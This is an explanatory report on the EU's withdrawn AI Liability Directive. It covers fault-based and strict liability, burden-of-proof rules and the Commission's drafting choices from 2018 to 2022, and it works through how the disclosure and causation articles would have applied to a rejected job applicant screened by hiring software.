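# Why the EU's AI Liability Directive failed and what that means for safety incentives

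## Fault, strict liability and proof: the law the proposal set out to change

The AI Liability Directive was a draft law that the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed in September 2022. It would have made it easier for people harmed by an artificial intelligence system to prove their case in court and win compensation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the draft, and formally did so that October.

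The draft dealt with rules of proof and mostly did not change who owes compensation for what. To understand those rules, readers need to know the compensation law that national courts already apply.

### Three ways to claim

If a cleaning firm floods a customer's kitchen, the customer can sue under their contract. A passer-by hit by the firm's van has no contract with anyone involved and must rely on tort law, which determines when people must compensate others for harm they cause, regardless of any agreement. Each EU country has its own tort law, but the general rule in nearly all of them is fault-based liability, or negligence, under which the injurer pays only if they failed to take the care the law requires.

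To win such a claim, the injured person usually has to prove damage, fault, and a causal link between them, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the draft. The damage must be of a kind that national law protects. Bodily injury and broken property count everywhere, but some countries compensate purely financial loss only under extra conditions, and they disagree on whether lost data is property. Fault means breach of a duty of care, a standard of conduct that the law sets to avoid harm to others. Sometimes a statute defines the duty. Often, according to *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies that the Commission set up in 2018, a court has to work out after the event what a prudent person would have done. Even a claimant who proves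 gross carelessness loses without proof that it caused the injury.

Fault is only one basis for a liability claim. The Commission's example is a road accident, which can support three claims at once. If the driver was looking at a phone and the brakes were badly made, the injured person has a fault-based claim against the driver and a defect-based claim against the manufacturer. In many countries, the injured person also has a strict liability claim against the vehicle's owner, even if the owner did nothing wrong.

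Under strict liability, the injurer pays for harm they caused even if they took due care. The claimant only has to show that the relevant risk materialised, which for a car can mean little more than showing that it was in operation at the time. The usual justification is that the owner benefits from exposing others to the danger. Legislators adopted this rule mostly from the nineteenth century on, as trains, motor vehicles, power lines and pipelines arrived, and they often capped damages or made insurance compulsory. Its scope varies by country. Italy and Croatia, among others, have a general rule for dangerous activities, while Malta applies fault liability even to traffic accidents.

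Existing law handles some AI cases easily. Under Austrian law, the vehicle's owner pays even when an AI system was steering, according to the University of Graz's *Who is liable for AI failures*. The same source treats it as an open question which rules apply when an AI system gets a cancer diagnosis wrong. Strict liability for operating software as such was almost unknown in Europe when the Expert Group surveyed the field.

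Defect-based liability makes the producer pay without proof of fault, but only if the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The EU introduced it for all member states with the Product Liability Directive of 1985. The Expert Group, like many lawyers, also calls this strict liability, but the claimant must prove more than in a strict liability claim against a car's owner, who pays because the car hit someone. To make the manufacturer pay, the claimant must show that something about the car was unsafe and that this caused the injury, but not how the flaw got there.

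The 1985 rules also let only natural persons claim, and only for death, injury or more than €500 of damage to consumer property. Producers were not liable for defects that arose after the product went on the market, for instance through a software update, and it was unclear whether software counted as a product (a revised directive of 2024 says that it does). Other claimants had to rely on national law, which usually required them to prove fault. They included people rejected by a hiring system because of their sex, businesses whose machinery a robot wrecked, and anyone suing the firm that operated the product instead of the one that built it.

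### Who loses when nobody knows

The burden of proof determines which side loses when a fact stays unproved. In a fault-based claim, the injured person normally bears it for all three elements, so uncertainty favours the defendant.

The standard of proof varies between national courts. According to the Expert Group, most continental courts traditionally require near certainty, or at least a high degree of probability, before they accept a fact. Common-law courts, such as Ireland's, require only a probability above 50%. If a claimant's evidence makes it 60% likely that a firm's carelessness caused her injury, she should recover her whole loss in Ireland but nothing in a country that requires near certainty.

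National laws have long had ways of easing the claimant's burden of proof. The mildest is prima facie evidence, where a court infers the cause of an outcome from what typically causes it, and the defendant can defeat the inference by showing a genuine possibility that something else happened. A rebuttable presumption goes further, because the court treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. It normally applies only once the claimant has established certain other facts. In medical malpractice cases, for example, courts have tended to presume against a party who should have kept a record and cannot produce it. A full reversal puts the burden on the defendant from the outset. Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Slovakia presume fault as a general rule, so defendants have to show they were careful.

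The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) chose rebuttable presumptions as the least intrusive tool available and rejected a reversal of the burden of proof, which the Commission feared would hamper innovation. The choice matters because when nobody can reconstruct what happened, the party with the burden of proof bears the loss. Legislators usually shift the burden because they expect the claimant to fail, and the Expert Group observes that the defendant will typically not find the task any easier.

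### What AI does to the evidence

The Commission used a hypothetical accident to show the difficulty. A company cleans a city with a fleet of autonomous robots, which one employee supervises remotely. A robot fails to distinguish a colourful baby stroller from a similarly patterned advertising banner behind it, and drives into the stroller. The collision injures the baby, damages the stroller and causes psychological trauma to the father, who sees it happen.

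If a person had been driving, the father could have testified that the driver was looking the other way. Here, the vision software may have misread the scene, its supplier may have failed to provide an available update, or the cleaning company may have failed to install it. The supervisor may have been inattentive, the control interface may have broken down, or somebody may have tampered with the sensors. Each would mean a different defendant and a different breach, and the father cannot tell from what he saw which one happened.

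Opacity is part of the trouble. The Expert Group compares two smoke detectors that stay silent in a fire. If bad wiring caused the failure, an electrician can find the fault and perhaps even see it. If the device's built-in software caused it, someone has to analyse the code and how it suits the hardware. With a system that has learned its behaviour from data, even expert analysis may not explain why a given input led to a given output. In the stroller case, the Commission thought an expert with full logs might rule out some causes, such as jammed sensors, but would probably still be unable to clearly link any one input to the collision.

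Autonomous systems pose a different problem, because there may be no human error. A developer can follow current best practice and release a legal system that later makes a harmful choice nobody programmed. The Expert Group asks whether the decision to market such a system, or to use it in a particular setting, could itself be the breach of duty. It gives no general answer, and in 2019 courts had few established standards for judging the question.

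The Commission saw no such problem where an AI system advises and a person decides, as when a doctor acts on a suggested diagnosis, because there is a human act to examine. Cristina Frattone disagrees in *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an article on the constitutional-law blog Verfassungsblog, because people who work with such systems may rely heavily on the output and fail to scrutinise it. Her objection seems right as far as it goes. A doctor who follows a recommendation that most colleagues would also have followed may not be at fault, and the injured patient then again has to look for an error inside the system.

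The number of firms involved can also complicate a claim. One company may build the model, another fit it into a product, a third supply the updates and a fourth operate the product. European courts disagree about what to do when any of several parties could have caused the harm. Some dismiss the claim against all of them. Under the majority view, each is liable for the full sum, but as a rule only if each was at fault.

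The people the claimant wants to sue usually hold the records that could settle such questions. The AI Act, the EU's safety regulation for AI, was still a draft in 2022, and regulators enforce it with fines. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it (the 2022 proposal said "user"). Its strictest duties, which include documentation and logging, apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning those in uses that the Act lists as risky, such as hiring. The Act gives an injured person no right to see the documentation or logs, and the Commission presented court-ordered disclosure of evidence as the remedy. Trade secrets are a further barrier. Frattone cites a 2014 judgment in which Germany's highest civil court let a credit-scoring company keep its formula confidential.

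The claimant has to pay for all of this before anyone knows whether the claim is good. Legal experts whom the consultancy Deloitte questioned for the Commission estimated the extra lawyers' fees in an Austrian AI case at between €6,500 and €58,000. For many countries, they expected the cost of legal and technical expertise to more than double. With costs this high, a claimant with a modest injury would sensibly give up.

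These were forecasts. The Commission conceded in 2022 that no court had yet decided a case in which the problem had arisen, because most of the systems it had in mind were not yet on the market. Besides the experts' estimates, it had an open consultation with self-selected respondents. Of 227 who answered, 74% agreed that victims could find it hard to prove their claims when the AI is opaque and complex. Even among businesses, which had the most to lose from easier claims, more agreed (41%) than disagreed (28%).

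### Twenty-seven tort laws and one directive

A claimant's chances also depend on the country where the damage occurs, because its law normally governs the claim. A robot operator working across the EU therefore faces 27 liability regimes. The EU has harmonised only parts of the field: liability for defective products, some data protection and competition claims, and motor insurance, but not liability for motor accidents. Even under the harmonised product rules, countries still disagreed decades after 1985 on whether the €500 figure was a threshold, above which the victim recovers everything, or a deductible.

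Governments have seldom wanted more harmonisation of tort law, which is old and differs in its basic concepts from one country to the next. The Commission itself wrote that a broad harmonisation "would not be promising". But in its *AI Subsidiarity Grid* (2022), a checklist of reasons for acting at EU level, it argued that AI would widen these differences, because Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal had all mentioned liability in their AI strategies and each would probably legislate in its own tradition.

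The differences also shaped the form of the draft. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own law. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI liability in Europe* (2022), published shortly before the proposal, attributed the Commission's move towards a directive to the overlap between national tort regimes and the great differences among them. For both kinds of law, the Commission normally drafts the text, and the European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of national ministers, can each amend it. The text becomes law only if both approve the same version.

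The Commission also needed a treaty power to act, and it relied on the one that allows the EU to remove obstacles to trade between its members. It therefore had to show a problem for the market as well as for victims, which helps explain why the proposal's explanatory memorandum opens with a survey of companies. Among firms that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, 43% named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. The polling company Ipsos telephoned 9,640 firms in the EU, Norway, Iceland and the UK for this survey, the Commission's *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence* (2020).

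The 43% finding is valid but covers only the 18% of firms that planned to adopt AI, so it represents roughly 8% of all firms. Another 42% were already using at least one AI technology under the existing rules. The European Commission reported that 33% of all firms saw liability for damage as a major external challenge, the same share as for data standardisation. The memorandum also ranked liability among the top three barriers to AI use. For firms as a whole, that can be true only of external barriers, since 57% cited difficulty hiring skilled staff, 52% the cost of adoption and 49% the cost of adapting their operations.

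It is also unclear whether the firms that named liability as an obstacle disliked not knowing when they would have to pay, or simply disliked paying. The Commission interpreted their answers mainly as concern about uncertainty, and proposed to reduce that uncertainty with a measure that would also help more claimants win.

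## How the proposal was drafted, 2018 to 2022

When the Commission took up AI liability in 2018, the debate was largely about who should pay, and many participants favoured strict liability for the most dangerous uses. In 2022 the Commission proposed rules on evidence and left strict liability to a later review.

In November 2019, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended strict liability for anyone who operates a technology that exposes others to an increased risk of harm, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. It reasoned that operators control the danger, and added the usual argument that they benefit from the technology. Firms using less dangerous technology would stay under fault-based liability, with duties to select, run, monitor and maintain it properly. The group also suggested compulsory insurance for the riskier uses and saw no need to give AI systems legal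 personality.

The experts also recommended that producers build in logging where appropriate, and that the burden of proof shift to a party that failed to keep logs or hand them over. They proposed helping claimants prove their case where the defendant had broken a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The European Commission later credited the group with this idea, which became a central provision of the 2022 draft.

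In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, which set out policy plans for discussion. It stated that people harmed by AI should have the same level of protection as people harmed by other technologies, an objective that shaped the later choices. Commission staff came to treat this level as a maximum as well as a minimum, and objected to rules that would leave AI victims better off than other victims.

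### Parliament's draft regulation

The European Parliament cannot normally propose EU laws, but it can formally ask the Commission to do so. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is such a request, with a complete draft regulation attached. Parliament adopted it on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, wrote the underlying report, according to wired-gov's *AI rules*, and later led Parliament's work on the directive.

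The draft regulation targeted operators, a wider group than the AI Act's deployers. A frontend operator controls a risk connected with the system and benefits from its use, as the cleaning company does in the stroller example. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support, as a software firm might if it kept updating the robots. Parliament compared the operator's position to that of a car owner. If there were several operators, the victim could recover the full sum from any of them, and that operator could then recover part of it from the others according to how much control each had.

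Parliament left firms that only built a system outside this regime and subject to the defect-based rules of the Product Liability Directive. Those rules also took precedence where a backend operator counted as the producer. A developer would therefore have faced strict liability mainly when it ran its own system. Other developers would have faced indirect pressure, because an operator that had compensated a victim could sue the producer of a defective system.

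Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable for death, injury, property damage and significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. They could not have defended themselves by arguing that the system had acted autonomously, only by pointing to force majeure or the victim's own fault.

The AI Act did not yet exist, and Parliament used its own definition of a "high-risk" system as an autonomous one with significant potential to harm people at random, beyond what anyone could reasonably expect. Parliament contrasted people in a public square, who do not know they are exposed, with hospital patients who have agreed to the use of an AI system in surgery. The Commission would have kept an exhaustive list of high-risk systems and reviewed it at least every six months.

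Parliament capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and immaterial harm. The caps applied to each operation of a system, however many people it hurt. If a driverless shuttle injured 20 people with losses of €500,000 each, they would have shared €2 million, or €100,000 each. Parliament suggested that member states set up temporary compensation funds for such cases.

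Operators of high-risk systems would also have had to carry insurance up to the capped amounts. Caps make a new risk easier to insure, but they weaken the incentive to prevent very large accidents, since the operator would pay no more under this rule for a disaster than for one very serious injury.

All other AI systems would have stayed under fault-based liability, with fault presumed. An operator could have avoided liability by proving that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. It would still have had to pay for harm caused by a hacker's tampering if the hacker could not be traced or had no money. Parliament also wanted strict liability for unlisted systems that repeatedly caused serious harm.

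### The consultation of 2021 and 2022

The Commission's open consultation ran from 18 October 2021 to 10 January 2022 and drew 233 responses to its questions on AI. They came from 21 member states and some countries outside the EU, with 91 from Germany. Citizens sent 95, and companies and business associations sent 92. Only seven consumer organisations and five national ministries took part.

The European Commission published these results for some of the main measures:

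| Measure | EU citizens in favour | Consumer groups, researchers and NGOs in favour | Businesses in favour | Businesses against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI records for damages claims | 87% | 94% | 33% | 31% |
| Inferring facts from a refusal to disclose | 84% | 68% | 22% | 63% |
| Presuming that a provider's breach of its safety duties caused the harm | 90% | 81% | 30% | 41% |
| Strict liability, as an EU minimum that countries may exceed | 54% | 4 of 7 consumer groups | 14% | 70% |
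| Strict liability, identical in every country | 77% | None of 7 consumer groups | About 30% | 42% |

Respondents could support both versions of strict liability. Research institutions backed harmonisation in one form or the other. Consumer groups wanted countries to remain free to keep more generous rules. Businesses most disliked the minimum version, which would have allowed this, presumably because it would have brought strict liability without uniform law.

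Small firms answered differently from large ones. Nearly all of the nine small or medium-sized companies that responded individually approved of harmonised strict liability. They also supported the measures on proof. Associations representing mainly such firms were in most cases evenly split. The Commission explained small firms' interest in reform by saying that legal uncertainty costs them more and that they can be victims of AI themselves. That is plausible, but nine companies are too few to show what small firms in general wanted.

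After the consultation, the Commission held a workshop for member state governments, and the great majority could not confirm whether they supported or opposed a law. Commission staff suspected that the governments were withholding their positions until the negotiations. The Commission therefore drafted the law without knowing whether the Council wanted one.

### Three options, two with the same score

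The Commission's impact assessment compared three options. Option 1 contained only rules on proof. Claimants could obtain records that the AI Act would require firms to keep, courts would presume that a defendant's breach of the Act had caused the harm, and claimants would not have to explain how the system worked internally. Option 2 added strict liability for professional operators of certain autonomous systems that endanger the public, such as drones or vehicles, possibly with compulsory insurance. Option 3 combined the proof rules with a promise to reconsider strict liability later. The final draft required the Commission to carry out that review within five years of the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law.

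The Commission discarded two bolder ideas at an earlier stage. It rejected strict liability for all AI systems because this might deter investment and insurers might be unable to cover it. It also rejected Parliament's proposal to reverse the burden of proof for systems outside the high-risk list. Staff argued that this would put innovation at risk and favour victims of AI over other victims, doubted that it was politically feasible, and pointed out that 63% of business respondents opposed it. That last reason is hard to reconcile with the same staff document's statement that liable parties' interest in keeping compensation gaps "should not define public policy".

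The equal-protection objective is a less clear argument against strict liability. A pedestrian hit by an ordinary car can already rely on strict liability in almost every member state, so extending it to a driverless delivery vehicle would hardly give its victims special treatment. The argument is stronger where the same activity without AI falls under fault-based liability, and the Commission raised it for such cases.

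Staff scored each option on six criteria, on a scale from −5 to +5. Options 1 and 3 received 24 points each. Option 2 received 21, scoring one point lower on each of legal certainty, coherence and proportionality, mainly because of timing. So few of the systems were on the market that it was hard to write a precise list, and insurers had little claims data. The Commission also could not tell whether the proof rules would be enough by themselves.

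These were reasonable grounds for waiting, but the scores are less persuasive. All three options received four points for preventing uncompensated harm, even though the accompanying text says strict liability could do so "even more effectively" than the proof rules. An extra point for strict liability would not have changed the ranking, but it would have shown what the Commission was giving up by waiting.

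Options 1 and 3 received equal scores because their immediate legal rules were identical. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, had said of an earlier version that any scoring other than equal marks for effectiveness, efficiency and coherence would lack credibility. Staff changed the scores in response. The Commission then chose option 3 largely on political grounds, as a compromise that left Parliament's request open and spared businesses strict liability for the time being. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496* (2022) nevertheless says that option 3 "ranks highest", without mentioning the tie. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, criticised the approach as half-hearted.

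The Commission's main objective was to promote the use of AI, and it described encouraging firms to prevent damage as an "ancillary purpose" of the proof rules. It observed that strict liability leads to better precautions only if the liable person has cost-effective ways to prevent the harm. Partly for that reason, option 2 covered professional operators and excluded consumers, who can do little to control an autonomous system.

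### Where the €500 million came from

The Commission estimated that its preferred option would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. This was 5% of the part of the market that Deloitte estimated would be affected by uncertain and differing liability rules. Deloitte put that part at between €10.2 billion and €21.3 billion in 2025, up from between €1.7 billion and €5 billion in 2021. It based its estimate for each sector on the uptake of AI, the share of firms that saw liability as a barrier, and the potential of the systems to cause harm.

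That percentage is the weak point. Deloitte estimated that harmonised liability rules would raise cross-border trade in six types of AI products and services by about 5%, and the Commission applied the figure to the whole affected market. Deloitte also assumed a package that included harmonised strict liability, which the Commission had just postponed. Commission staff argued that the gains would come mainly from legal certainty, more uniform law and consumer trust, and that the proof rules alone could provide these. But Deloitte had not modelled the proof rules separately. The draft also let each country adopt rules more favourable to victims, and the Commission conceded that this would not create an entirely level playing field.

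The Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked staff to be more open about the limits of these numbers. It also noted that what businesses had said appeared to contradict the conclusion that benefits to business would outweigh costs. Its verdict was positive with reservations, and staff explained the uncertainty but kept the estimate.

Better numbers would have been hard to find at that stage. In a separate calculation for robotic vacuum cleaners, the Commission's in-house researchers found that the proof rules would raise total welfare by €30 million to €54 million. Parliament's research service had earlier put the value of EU action on AI liability at €54.8 billion by 2030, counting only faster research and development. The Commission did not adopt that figure because it was not tied to any clearly defined set of rules.

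Under the chosen option, liability insurance premiums would rise by an estimated €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year, on a total of more than €42 billion. Adding strict liability and compulsory insurance would have brought the increase to at most €37.6 million. If those figures were roughly right, the cost of insurance was not a strong reason to put off strict liability.

In *AI Liability*, a policy brief for the German think tank cep, Kullas and Harta (2024) supported the proof rules but doubted that they would help the single market. They argued that rules of civil procedure do not stop a company from selling an AI product abroad. Differences in such rules may affect its profits but not its production costs, and under the EU Court of Justice's case law only differences in production costs count as a significant distortion of competition. This distinction is not entirely clear, since firms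 also pay for insurance and legal advice. But if Kullas and Harta are right, the Commission's estimate was too optimistic and its legal power to propose the directive was also in doubt, because that power depended on a benefit to the single market.

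## What the proposal would have changed in court

Two of the nine articles in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would have changed what happens in court. Article 3 covered access to evidence and Article 4 covered causation. Both would have applied only to fault-based claims outside contract, and only to damage that occurred after the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law.

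A hiring case shows how the two articles would have worked. A logistics company advertises a job that pays €3,000 a month and receives 200 applications. It uses software bought from a specialist developer to score each CV and automatically reject everyone below a cut-off. The software rejects an applicant who meets every requirement in the advertisement but has a four-year gap in her CV from raising children. She finds no other work for ten months and loses €30,000 in earnings. The software is a high-risk AI system under the AI Act because it is used for hiring. The developer is the provider and the employer is the deployer, or "user" in the 2022 draft.

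Her only evidence is an email, but under the ordinary rules she has to prove that one of the two firms was careless, that its carelessness led the software to reject her, and that the rejection cost her €30,000.

### Getting hold of the records

Under Article 3, she could have looked for evidence before deciding whether to sue. She would first have had to ask the employer or the developer for the relevant records. If they refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure. The Commission expected this step to prevent some hopeless lawsuits and to help injured people work out which firm to sue.

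The firms would have faced consequences only for disobeying a court order, not for refusing her letter. Hacker contrasts this with EU discrimination law. In *Meister*, a 2012 case about a rejected job applicant, the EU Court of Justice held that she had no right to the employer's information, but that the employer's refusal to share any could count against it. Hacker accepts the draft's milder rule because a person who was refused could then obtain a court order.

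To get that order, she had to present enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. The draft did not define "plausible", and she could offer little beyond her CV, the advertisement and the time of the email. Kullas and Harta point to a similar test in German competition law, where the Federal Court of Justice requires a certain probability based on concrete evidence, but not an overwhelming one. A judge who followed that approach might well grant her request. Hacker is more pessimistic, because people who suspect discrimination often fail to gather even the initial facts that would shift the burden of proof. He suggested that evidence of damage and of an AI system's involvement should be enough, unless the claimant competes with the defendant. That exception would ease Kullas and Harta's worry that rivals could use cheap disclosure requests to learn about each other's products.

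The court could order firms to disclose only what was necessary and proportionate. The Commission gave the example of the parts of records or data sets that a claimant needs to prove a breach of the AI Act. In the hiring case, that might mean the composition of the training data, the developer's test results and the log of her application, but probably not the whole model. The judge also had to weigh the firms' interests, especially in protecting their trade secrets, and could limit who read the documents or attended hearings. Once the applicant had sued, she could ask the court to make the firms preserve evidence. She could also obtain records from a firm she had not sued, but only after making every proportionate attempt to get them from the defendant.

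Critics disagree about how much this would have revealed. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) argued that the draft covered only evidence of compliance with the AI Act, such as risk assessments, and left out source code, audit logs and any chance to reverse-engineer a system. Courts would therefore have examined whether a firm followed the rules, not why its software produced a particular result. The draft in fact covered any relevant evidence about the system, and one recital (an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose) mentioned logs. But the criticism is probably right about what would have happened in practice. Hacker also expected claimants to concentrate on the AI Act's paperwork, and he doubted that they or their judges could understand documents written for engineers and regulators.

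Hacker found a more serious gap in the condition that evidence be at the firm's disposal. A developer that ignored the AI Act's duty to keep records would have had nothing to disclose, and a court could not have penalised it under Article 3 for failing to produce what it did not have. Yet the Commission had presented disclosure as an extra incentive to keep records. Hacker proposed extending disclosure to everything a firm is legally required to hold, which would have come closer to the Expert Group's recommendation on missing logs.

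If a defendant had the evidence but disobeyed the order, the court would have had to presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption. The rule would have applied only to defendants in a damages claim. If the applicant sued only the employer, and the developer, which was not a party to the case, ignored an order, the court could not have presumed a breach by either of them.

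Varošanec and Vellinga (2023), in *Proposed AI Liability Directive*, argued that this rule gave firms a way to avoid disclosure. A developer whose scoring method is worth millions might accept the presumption, pay the applicant €30,000 and keep its documents secret. The flaw would stay hidden, and the software would keep rejecting other people with gaps in their CVs. The developer might still have had to disclose the documents, because the Commission assumed that national courts would keep their own means of enforcing orders. But most rejected applicants never sue, so the concern is reasonable for any system that makes thousands of small decisions.

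### From the developer's mistake to the rejection

The applicant's case is a chain with two links. The first runs from a firm's mistake to the software's output, and the second from the output to her loss. Article 4 would have helped her with the first link only. The court had to presume it if three conditions were all met:

1. The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it because the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order. The fault had to be a breach of a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
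2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output, or the system's failure to produce one, gave rise to the damage.

Suppose the records show that almost none of the CVs used to train the software contained a career break. An expert concludes that the data did not represent the people the software would assess, which breaches the AI Act's rules on data quality. Because the applicant has such a break, the flaw is reasonably likely to have lowered her score. If the missing CVs had instead come from people with foreign diplomas, and she had a local diploma, the second condition would fail. The Commission's example of an irrelevant fault was failing to file documents with an authority, and its example of a relevant one was letting a system operate outside its permitted area, where the damage then occurred.

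Without the presumption, she would have to prove that better data would have raised her score above the cut-off. That might mean retraining the software, and even then the answer could be unclear, because systems trained on balanced data also make mistakes. With the presumption, the developer would have to disprove the link between its data and her score. It could, for example, run her CV through the software again without the gap. If her score still fell below the cut-off, the developer would have a strong argument that its data on career breaks had made no difference. Moving this task to the developer was sensible, since it has the model and can run the test easily.

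The applicant would still have had to find the defendant's mistake and pay someone to prove it. Hacker notes that even an expert can judge whether training data were representative only after examining them in detail. A court could have ordered the defendant to disclose the data, but the draft would have presumed fault only if the defendant disobeyed the order.

For providers of high-risk systems, only certain faults counted. The claimant had to show one of five breaches of the AI Act:

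- poor-quality data for training, validation or testing
- insufficient transparency
- a design that did not allow effective human oversight
- inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity
- failure to immediately correct, withdraw or recall a system that broke the rules

Breaches of the Act's duties on technical documentation and logging were not on the list. Courts would also have had to take into account what the provider had done to manage risks. If the developer had been careless in some other way, such as selling the software to a client it knew would leave it unattended, the applicant could still have sued under national law, but without the presumption. The Commission reasoned that the AI Act fully harmonises the requirements for high-risk systems, so courts should not hold providers to additional ones. A developer that complied with those five requirements would therefore have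 faced little risk from the presumption, which did not reward precautions beyond them.

The list of breaches that could count against the employer was more open. The draft named two: using or monitoring the system contrary to its instructions, including failing to suspend it when necessary, and feeding it irrelevant data. Breaches of other duties under EU or national law could also count, so the applicant might have relied on rules against sex discrimination in recruitment.

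Hacker found a flaw in the drafting of Article 4. If the instructions require the employer to have a recruiter check rejections before they go out, and nobody does, the employer is in breach. But the software scored the applicant before any recruiter could have looked, so the employer could easily rebut the presumption by showing that the output would have been the same. The applicant needed a presumption that the missing check had caused her loss, and Article 4 contained none.

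Hacker considered it far-fetched that earlier checks might have led someone to correct the software before it reached the claimant. This seems less far-fetched in hiring, where an employer that had monitored a year of rejections might have noticed that people with career breaks were always rejected and switched the software off. The flaw therefore mattered more for failures to check an individual decision than for failures to monitor a system over time.

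### When the presumption was narrower

Even if the applicant met all three conditions, the employer or the developer could prevent the presumption by showing that she had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. This exception applied only to high-risk systems, and the Commission was thinking of the documentation and logs required by the AI Act. It hoped the exception would encourage firms to be more open. The exception also meant that a successful disclosure request could weaken the applicant's position later. Hacker asked whether "expertise" included experts she would have to hire, and thought not, because the draft aimed to spare claimants unnecessary expense. Kullas and Harta object that the firm had to prove what the applicant could access but had no right to ask her for evidence. They consider this a breach of the procedural equality that a fair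 trial requires.

For systems that were not high-risk, the draft gave claimants no right to disclosure under Article 3, and the presumption applied only if the court considered it excessively difficult for them to prove the causal link. A chatbot on the employer's website that wrongly told the applicant the vacancy had closed would probably not be high-risk. The judge could take the chatbot's opacity and autonomy into account, and the applicant did not have to explain how it worked. Hacker objected that some systems outside the high-risk list are just as opaque and dangerous, such as driverless cars and emotion recognition under the AI Act as it then stood. He also noted that the draft had no special rule for systems that the Act bans, and argued that anyone who uses one should pay for the harm regardless of fault.

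Private users would have had more protection, because the presumption would apply to them only if they had materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or had failed to set those conditions although they were required and able to do so. Hacker's example is an owner who puts a robot lawnmower on a gravel path, where it throws a stone at a pedestrian. An owner who switched the machine on and followed the instructions would not have faced the presumption.

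### The €30,000

Hacker expected the link from output to damage to be the easiest for claimants to prove, since the damage happens to them. That is true when a robot breaks someone's leg, but in the hiring case this link is probably the hardest to prove, and the draft would not have made it easier.

The software removed the applicant from the first round. To recover €30,000 in lost salary, she has to prove that she would otherwise have got the job. If she would have been one of five equally strong finalists, her chance was 20%. A court would not award her the salary, whether it requires near certainty or only a probability above 50%. Some countries, including France, compensate people for losing a chance, and a French court might award her about €6,000. The directive would not have changed any of this, because it left the standard of proof, the definition of causation and the calculation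 of damages to national law.

Her loss is also purely financial, meaning it does not result from an injury or damage to property. French tort law in principle treats such losses like any other. Germany's general negligence rule protects life, body, health, freedom, property and comparable rights, but not earnings alone. A German claimant in her position can usually recover only if the defendant broke a statute that protects people like her from that kind of loss. A German court would therefore have to decide whether the AI Act's data rules are such a statute.

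The directive's first condition raised a similar question in every country, because it required the breached duty to be meant to protect against the damage that occurred. The draft's definition of a duty of care included standards that protect fundamental rights, such as equality. If the software disadvantaged the applicant because of a gap that mostly women have, she could argue that the rules on training data exist partly to prevent this. If it only misread a date, it may have broken the accuracy rule, but she would find it harder to argue that that rule exists to protect her income.

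So her claim would have been strongest in a country that compensates both lost chances and purely financial loss, against a developer whose data clearly breached the rules. In Germany, the same evidence might have won her nothing, even with the presumption. People with her kind of loss still had the most to gain from the directive because, as Frattone points out on Verfassungsblog, even the revised Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial loss. The applicant could also have brought a discrimination claim, where facts that suggest discrimination shift the burden of proof, but that claim would have been against the employer, not the developer.

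### If a recruiter made the final decision

The outcome would have been different if the software only ranked the applicants and a recruiter looked at the ranking and clicked "reject". Recital 15 excluded claims where the AI system only supplied information or advice and a person's assessment, followed by a human act or omission, caused the damage. On that reading, the applicant would have lost both the disclosure order and the presumption, and would have had to prove under ordinary national law that the recruiter was careless.

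The Commission thought that cases in which a person made the final decision left a human act to examine, but Hacker feared that firms would appoint someone to approve the software's results without thinking. The AI Act made the problem worse, because it requires providers to design high-risk systems for human oversight and deployers to carry it out. The more closely an employer followed the Act, the more likely its decisions would have been to fall outside the directive. EU data protection law also lets people ask for human intervention in certain fully automated decisions, so a job applicant who did this could have lost the directive's help if a recruiter then confirmed the rejection. Hacker wanted the restriction deleted.

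Kullas and Harta see some merit in the exclusion because it keeps people responsible for their own decisions and lets firms use imperfect systems while improving them. But like Frattone, they worry about over-reliance on AI and suggest that judges could have narrowed the exclusion by drawing on the Court of Justice's December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that an automatically generated credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if it plays a determining role in whether a bank grants a loan.

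In hiring, the test would turn on what the recruiter actually did. If the recruiter rejected 150 people in ten minutes, the software had in effect decided. This reading is plausible, especially as the binding text referred only to damage caused by an AI system's output. But the ruling concerned a different law, so the applicant could not have counted on it. She would also have needed the employer's records to show that the directive applied, and might not have been able to get them without first showing that.

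### Why the Commission stopped there

Frattone criticises the draft for leaving open what counts as fault, which duties of care apply and what a firm should have foreseen. In the hiring case, the draft did not specify how many rejections a careful company checks. The AI Act settles some of these questions for high-risk systems. For the rest, a court would ask what a reasonable person would have done.

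The Commission left this out deliberately, so that its rules could fit into any national system. The causation rule also came close to its aim of equal protection, at least for a claimant who could prove a breach but could not examine how the system worked. Restricting disclosure to high-risk systems spared other firms from keeping records that the AI Act did not require. Hacker considered this reason weak, because the Commission's parallel proposal on product liability allowed disclosure for all kinds of products.

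Kullas and Harta supported the presumption of causation but objected to compulsory disclosure before a lawsuit. They also thought each country should choose its own penalty for disobeying a disclosure order.

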